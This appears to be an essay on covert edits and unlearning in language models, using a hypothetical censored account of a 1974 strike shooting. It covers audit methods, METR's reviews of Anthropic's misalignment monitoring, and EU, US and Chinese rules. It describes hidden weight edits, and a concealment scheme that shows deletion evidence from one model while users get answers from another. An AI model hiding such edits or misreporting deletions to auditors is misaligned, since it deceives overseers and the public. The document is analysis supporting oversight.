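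Liang and colleagues estimate that proving a test of 512 tokens would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. They added up measurements of separate operations on artificial inputs, so a complete run could take longer. They also warn against treating such a certificate as evidence of where a model came from. If the engineer made the edit before the company committed to any version, the auditor would find a high loss but have nothing to compare it with.

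### Published prompts, change logs and declarations

The easiest way to censor a chatbot is through its system prompt, and publishing the prompt would expose this. Outsiders have already used xAI's published prompts to follow changes to Grok. But the engineer's edit is in the weights, so it would not appear in a published prompt. An operator could also publish one prompt and use another, unless attested hardware confirms which one is in use.

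A change log could record edits to the weights, but the operator writes it. An entry such as "Improved answers about labour history" could be an honest summary of a hundred corrections, or it could hide the addition of one false account. To be useful, an entry would have to name the facts that changed. If such an entry were false, an employee would at least have a specific claim to contradict.

*Position* proposes a voluntary "Edit Declaration Badge" for sites that host models. Publishers would disclose which editing methods they used and which facts they changed, and the site would reward them with a badge and a prominent place in its collections. This would help honest publishers distinguish routine updates from tampering. But a company that wanted to hide the shooting could declare 200 genuine corrections, leave out its edit about the miners and still receive the badge. *Position* acknowledges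 that hosting sites rarely verify what publishers say about their models, and calls for checks that an updated model came from the stated training.

It also suggests designing models that lose their general abilities if anyone edits them without a private key. This might deter strangers from altering a downloaded model, but it would not stop the developer, who holds the key.

### When a deletion should leave no trace

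All these records become harder to justify when the deleted material is personal. Suppose someone asks a company to delete a leaked medical record. If outsiders can tell that the model has unlearned something about this person, they learn that the data existed and that the person wanted it deleted. A good privacy deletion should therefore leave no sign. But the person who made the request needs evidence that the company complied, and the public needs evidence that the company did not use the same procedure to delete a politician's voting record.

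Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven unlearning methods against these competing demands. They checked whether each method made the model forget the material, preserved its other knowledge, hid the deletion from outsiders and gave the provider evidence that the deletion had happened, which they call *auditability*. No method met all four criteria. The table shows results for five methods after unlearning a tenth of the TOFU questions. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

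| Method | Forgets | Keeps other knowledge | Conceals the deletion | Auditable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | No | No | Partly | No |
| Gradient difference | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| NPO | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| RMU | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DPO | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

To measure auditability, the provider calculates each answer's drift from the original model to the unlearned one and divides it by the number of tokens in the answer to get the answer's *gap*. The auditability score is the probability that a randomly chosen deleted answer has a larger gap than a randomly chosen retained one, so guessing would score 0.5. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, gradient ascent scored 0.62, and nine of the other methods scored above 0.96.

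The provider holds both models, selects the examples, computes this score and reports it. A high score does not show that the list of deleted material is complete or that the public is using the model the provider measured.

The fix that Tiwary and colleagues propose makes this problem worse. They first train the unlearned model to widen the gap, which improves the provider's evidence. A concealment step then screens the service's answers so that users cannot easily tell what was deleted. The answers still come from the original model, and the unlearned model only decides which ones to block, so this is suppression in the sense used earlier. The provider can show near-perfect evidence of deletion from one model while users get their answers from another that still contains the material.

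On the TOFU questions, the two steps improved auditability and concealment for most methods. They worked less well on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books whose forget and retain sets overlap heavily. Texts about a strike and about a shooting during it would overlap in the same way. On the MUSE news articles, the average score for retained knowledge fell from 0.57 to 0.38. Tiwary and colleagues also warn against using their approach on open-weight models, because an attacker with the weights might exploit the widened gap to recover the deleted data.

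An auditor could make the same measurement more trustworthy by choosing the examples and requiring proof that the service runs the model being tested. If the auditor found a large gap for sentences about the miners, the company would have to explain it.

### Disclosing deletions without exposing people

Operators could reduce the conflict by giving different people different amounts of detail.

**Counts by category** would reveal the least. A company might report that in one quarter it made 1,200 privacy deletions, 300 copyright deletions and 40 corrections to historical facts, including two corrections that a government requested. Journalists could then ask about those two. But the company could file the miners' shooting under privacy, perhaps because an officer had asked it to remove his name. Very small counts can also identify people, so the company might have to combine some categories.

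**A sealed list** would let an auditor check the filing. On the day of each release, the company would publish a hash of the complete list of deletions and edits, and an auditor could later read the list and confirm that it matched the hash. The company would have to add a long random string to the list before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could guess a short list by hashing likely entries, such as a politician's name, until one matched. The hash would stop the company from rewriting the list after a complaint, but it could not reveal an edit that the company had left off. To find one, the auditor would need to compare the old and new models on facts that are not on the list.

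**Delayed publication** would eventually let historians and journalists do some of this checking. It suits edits to public history and some security-related removals, where secrecy matters only for a time. Entries about medical records would have to stay sealed, because those records are still private after ten years. The right delay also depends on the subject. If a company hides a report about an election candidate, publishing the entry a year later would be too late for voters to use it.

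## Outside auditors and what the law requires

A sealed list of edits protects the public only if someone independent can open it, compare it with the models and publish the result. In the European Union and China, only officials can demand anything close to that. US federal agencies can ask the companies that sell them models for documents, but usually not for the weights. Everyone else has to rely on what operators choose to disclose.

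### What an auditor would need

If an auditor suspects that a company has edited its chatbot's account of the 1974 strike, the most useful evidence would be earlier versions of the model, since the most sensitive tests for a small edit compare two versions. The auditor should also get the last copies saved before each release, in case the company made the edit before release. The auditor needs access to the weights too, though supervised use on the company's computers would be enough. Because weights do not show who asked for a change, the auditor also needs the company's records of changes, including deletion requests and letters from governments.

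The auditor should write the questions before seeing any answers. An auditor who can keep searching will always find a few events that the new version describes less fully, and can pick the ones that suit a political story. Publishing a hash of the question list at the start would prove that the auditor didn't alter it later. Part of the list has to stay secret until the audit ends, or the company could restore the answers to the listed questions and leave its other edits in place.

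Some of the questions should come from a random draw. If an operator has altered $k$ of the $N$ facts on a long list and the auditor tests $n$ of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered fact is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^n$$

An auditor who tests 5,000 facts drawn at random from a list of 100,000 historical facts would have an 86% chance of testing at least one altered fact if 40 had been altered, but only a 5% chance if one had. Random questions can therefore uncover a broad campaign but will probably miss an edit to one strike. To find such an edit, the auditor needs suggestions from people who know what somebody might want hidden, such as labour historians.

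The auditor must also be free to publish its findings. A contract could let the company remove trade secrets from them, but it should never let the company remove the subject of an edit, such as the fact that soldiers shot forty miners. Because either the company or the state may be the censor, neither should be able to choose the auditor on its own or cut off the auditor's funding.

### How unpublished material changed METR's assessments

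The best-documented audits with access to a developer's unpublished material concern risks other than censorship. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, has reviewed several reports by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. METR read the internal version and published its view on 20 October.

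In that assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring of the models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

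The unpublished examples changed Jurkovic and colleagues' view of one safeguard, but not their conclusion about the overall risk. Someone who read only the public version could not have made that correction. Their access was still limited. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, although it made no redactions.

In a second, deeper assessment, METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". However, the private report's central estimate was just below two, and it described a figure above two as plausible,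 according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

METR used the private report and the other data in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It concluded that catastrophic risks were low, but that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An operator's public account of an edit could similarly differ from its private one. For example, the operator might record only in an internal note that a ministry had asked for the casualty figures to be removed.

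The public saw little of the evidence behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A censorship audit should give readers at least this much information about its redactions.

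In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, makes the general case for publishing evidence. Outsiders cannot tell a careful investigation from a friendly one by its verdict alone. Publishing the evidence and methods lets other researchers reach their own conclusions and makes it harder for companies to get away with choosing a lenient auditor. She accepts that most investigations will fall short of this ideal because of redactions.

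Criticism can also lead a company to revise its claims. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed.

### Objections to deep access

The main argument for giving auditors deep access to a model is that they can sometimes identify the subject of an edit from the weights when the model's answers show only that something has changed.

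Companies object that weights and training records contain trade secrets. This is a good reason not to hand out copies, but an auditor can look for covert edits without them. The auditor could run the comparison on the company's computers and take away only a list of the facts on which the model's answers had changed, while the company kept a log of every command.

Giving more people access to the weights also creates a security risk, because a thief could bribe or hack any of them. Supervised work on company machines reduces this risk, and some developers already accept the remaining risk. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and a place to work. A Japanese news story, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), reported that Anthropic would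 have no veto over the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

METR's eleven-week assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about 27 weeks of one person's work. Few groups could do that much work for every release of every popular model. Auditors could reserve deep access for models that a quick test had flagged, and automate most of the comparison. But they would still need experts to judge whether a changed answer was a correction or a distortion.

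Auditors also have political views, which can bias their choice of questions. One who dislikes the government may ask about every event that embarrasses it and none that embarrasses the opposition. Fixing the questions in advance does not remove this bias. A better safeguard is to let rival groups each nominate some of the questions and to publish the full list, with the answers, after the audit. Readers who distrust the auditor could then check the questions that concern them.

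*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not independent enough of the company to be one. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that professional rules would disqualify an accountant with such ties, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at will. METR partly confirmed the last concern in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which acknowledged that depending on good relations with companies had influenced its process and its decisions not to make some claims.

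None of this shows that METR's conclusions were wrong, and METR publicly criticised Anthropic more than once. But an auditor that needs a company's permission for access is in a poor position to accuse that company of censorship. A legal right of access would remove the need for permission.

### The European Union: documents, deletion and data

European law does not clearly forbid covert edits, and it gives officials, but not the public, a way to find them. Article 53 of the AI Act requires the *provider* of a general-purpose model (usually its developer) to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The documentation covers the training methods, the data's sources and how the provider cleaned and filtered the data. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless their models pose what the Act calls *systemic risk*.

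Providers must also publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template asks for the web domains that supplied the most text. A developer could therefore list a newspaper's website without revealing that it had filtered out the paper's reports of the miners' shooting.

If the AI Office became suspicious of a model, the Commission could evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. This is the closest thing in European law to the audit described above. However, the Commission can use this power only to check compliance with the Act or to investigate systemic risk, and the Act contains no rule against removing a model's knowledge of a massacre.

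The law's provisions on systemic risk might cover some covert censorship. As Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) explain in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, and the first draft of the accompanying code of practice listed persuasion and manipulation among the risks. A campaign to rewrite a country's recent history in a popular model could qualify, but an edit to the account of one strike almost certainly would not.

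The Act also gives operators legitimate reasons to change a model. Marino and colleagues identify six ways unlearning could help companies comply with it, such as improving accuracy, reducing bias and respecting copyright. An operator that removed a model's knowledge of the shooting could record the change as an accuracy fix, and an official who read only the documentation would have no reason to question it.

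Privacy law can require a deletion. Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure, covers only the personal data of living people, so nobody can use it to erase an event. But the officer who commanded the soldiers in 1974 could ask a company to delete his name. The article exempts data necessary for freedom of expression and information, so the company should refuse if his role is still of public interest.

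The company first makes that decision in private. If it refuses, the officer can complain to a regulator. If it agrees, the readers who lose the information don't know about the request, so they can't object. In 2020 the Swedish data-protection authority even ordered Google to stop telling websites which of their pages it had removed from search results after privacy requests, because the notices undermined the removals.

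California's deletion right is harder to abuse in this way because state law defines personal information to exclude publicly available information and truthful information of public concern that a company obtained lawfully.

Marino and colleagues warn that malicious parties could submit fake deletion requests. An official could use one to hide their involvement altogether, or could persuade a private citizen to file a genuine request. In *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad recommend a privacy safeguard that would also help here. Companies would use the more rigorous unlearning methods for legally significant requests, partly because these methods leave a record that the company can defend in an audit, and lighter filters for everyday safety. An auditor could use the record to check whether a request about one officer had also removed information about the shooting.

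Article 40 of another law, the Digital Services Act, gives approved researchers a right of access to internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must be studying systemic risks, and a platform can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets. The rule covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates it as a platform or search engine of that size. Even then, it is unclear whether "data" would include old versions of a model's weights.

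### The compute threshold for people who modify a model

The AI Act's duties apply to providers, and somebody who alters another company's model can become one. Under an indicative test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Even then, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

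A common estimate of training compute is $C \approx 6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

$$C \approx 6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

so the threshold for modifying this model is about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations. An H200 chip performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations per second at the precision normally used for training. The table multiplies that speed by running times given earlier, and so overstates the computing that each change would need on such a chip.

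| Change | Chip time | Operations, at most | How many times larger the threshold is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edit with MEMIT | 8.7 seconds | $8.7 \times 10^{15}$ | 28 million |
| Unlearning 400 questions and answers | 40 minutes | $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ | 100,000 |
| 500,000 edits with StableEdit | 14 hours | $5 \times 10^{19}$ | 4,800 |

The unlearning run used Llama-2-7B, which is slightly smaller, but this hardly affects a gap of that size. The run's two chips would have to work at full speed for almost four years to reach the threshold.

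If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the guidelines substitute a fixed figure, which is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models. Half a million edits would take less than 1/600 of the computing in even the lower figure.

A hosting company could therefore download an open-weight model, rewrite its account of every strike since 1900 and offer it to Europeans without taking on a provider's duties. The threshold spares small firms paperwork, which makes sense because most fine-tuning is harmless. But it is based on how much effort a change takes, so covert edits, which take very little, can fall below it.

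The threshold doesn't exempt the original developer, which is already the provider and must keep its documentation current however small the change. But the developer could describe its editing methods in that documentation without naming any of the facts it edited.

### The United States: rules for models the government buys

The US rules for federal purchases come closer than the AI Act to forbidding covert edits, but they protect the government as a customer. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, sets two principles for language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" includes historical accuracy. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

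Quietly removing the shooting of the miners to protect the army would probably violate the first principle, and slanting the account to favour a party would violate the second. The exception for judgements that users can see resembles the secrecy condition for a covert edit, because it allows a slant only if it is declared.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, requires every agency that buys a language model to request four things from the vendor: its acceptable use policy; a summary document about the model, system or data; user guides; and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. None of these would normally mention an edit to what the model says about one event.

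An agency may ask for more information if its planned use justifies it, including system prompts, details of training that affects factual accuracy, the kinds of output that filters restrict, and the results of tests for political bias. A company that resells another developer's model may have to disclose the filters, prompts and fine-tuning it added. If agencies had asked for system prompts in February 2025, they could have seen the instruction in Grok that shielded Elon Musk and Donald Trump. The question about factual accuracy is the most relevant to an edit to the weights, but a vendor could answer it in general terms. Vought also advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as weights, which rules out the strongest tests in most cases.

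One item on the optional list deals directly with state censorship. Agencies can ask about changes a vendor made to comply with the regulations of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". That would cover changes made to comply with Chinese, EU or California regulations, but not changes made to satisfy the U.S. federal government or in response to an informal request.

The guidance also does not apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow it there. Agencies must amend existing contracts only where practicable. The guidance will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the office renews it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Vendors also give their answers to the agency, not to the public. A journalist could request the documents under the Freedom of Information Act,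 but the act exempts confidential commercial information.

Defenders and critics of the order disagree about whether it curbs slant or encourages it. Defenders can argue that its two principles, as written, would apply equally to left-wing and right-wing distortion. Critics can point to the preamble, which presents diversity, equity and inclusion as the main danger and names concepts such as systemic racism. A vendor that wanted to keep its contracts might play down well-documented racial discrimination because an official could mistake discussion of it for the ideology the order opposes. Most vendors sell similar models to the public, so this caution could also affect many users outside the government.

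The critics have the better argument about incentives, because the government judges neutrality on questions in which its leaders have an interest and can financially punish vendors for answers it considers wrong. Vought tells agencies to make the requirements material to payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. This creates a risk of slant, but it doesn't show that any agency has caused it. Agencies could help settle the dispute by publishing the outputs they treated as violations and the changes they requested, which the guidance doesn't require.

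The same weakness affects chatbots that the government runs. Vought suggests that agencies may need extra documentation for public-facing models, which would apply to America.gov. The agency could learn from this what Google or xAI had done to their models, but the public would not learn what instructions the agency had added. If an official had ordered the chatbot to stop discussing the 2020 election, these rules would not have revealed it.

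### China: a duty to suppress

Chinese law can require an operator to make a covert edit. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 forbids content that damages the country's image, in addition to the threats to state power, national unity and social stability mentioned earlier. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the problem with measures such as training the model further, and report to the authorities.

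An operator can comply by using a filter, so the measures do not require a change to the weights. But they list retraining as a remedy, and they do not require the operator to tell users which facts are affected. If the authorities considered an account of the miners' shooting subversive, the operator could remove it and report the removal to the regulator without telling the public. The categories of forbidden content are public, but they are too general for someone asking about the strike to learn from them that the account had been removed.

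A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these categories into tests. It took effect in November 2025 and is formally voluntary, but companies use its tests in the security assessments they need before offering a service to the public. Each provider builds its own question sets.

| Test | Minimum number of questions | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95% refused |
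| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | At most 5% refused |
| Questions that test the content of answers | 2,000 | At least 90% of sampled answers acceptable |

The second test covers subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. A model that refused everything sensitive would fail it. The safest response to a question about a national hero is therefore an answer with nothing objectionable in it, which may mean leaving something out. This gives developers a reason to replace refusals with selective accounts, a shift researchers have already observed in some Chinese models. The standard does not mention knowledge editing, and ordinary post-training and filters are probably enough to pass.

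China's rules also let regulators inspect providers. Under Article 19 of the measures, a provider must cooperate and explain where its training data came from, how people labelled it and how its algorithms work. Inspectors must keep trade secrets and state secrets confidential. On paper, this gives regulators some of the access that an auditor looking for covert edits would want, but they use it to check that the censorship works.

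### What new disclosure and audit rights would add

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that every leading AI company give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors have legal authority that the bank cannot revoke. A law could give approved auditors such authority by granting them a right to see old versions of models and records of changes, and by penalising companies that obstruct them. It would also have to direct auditors to check for censorship, since current proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks.

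An easier reform would be to require operators to report changes that governments request. The Digital Services Act has a similar rule, which requires online intermediaries to publish how many orders they receive to act against illegal content, broken down by the member state that issued them. US agencies could do something similar for the models they buy by removing the exception for the federal government from Vought's list and adding informal requests to it.

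These measures would work differently depending on who wanted the edit.

| Measure | If the company acts alone | If the government orders the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the facts that changed | Gives staff and auditors a specific claim to check | Fails if the order forbids disclosure |
| Counting government requests | Adds nothing | Shows that orders exist, but not their subjects |
| A legal right to audit | The most effective measure | Weak if the same government approves the auditors |
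| Depositing each version in another country | Allows a later comparison | Still works if the foreign library is free to open the copy |

When the government is the censor, its own enforcement agencies are unlikely to help, but independent courts might. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. But a month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it rejected a challenge to government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown a close enough link between that pressure and the removal of their posts. Users of an edited model would be worse off, because they would not know there was anything to challenge.

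Publishing the number of orders could provide the first clue, even if the orders are secret. US law already lets companies publish how many national security demands they receive in broad ranges, such as 0 to 249, though they usually cannot reveal the demands themselves. A similar rule for models would tell journalists and legislators that the government had ordered some edits, though it would not expose the miners' shooting. That would give them grounds to ask a court or a parliamentary committee to review the orders in private.

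In a country without independent courts, evidence would have to come from abroad. Copies of open-weight models are already beyond the government's reach. A developer of hosted models could deposit each version with a foreign university on terms that let researchers examine it after a fixed period. The government could forbid such deposits, and a company that depended on the government's goodwill would probably never offer to make them.
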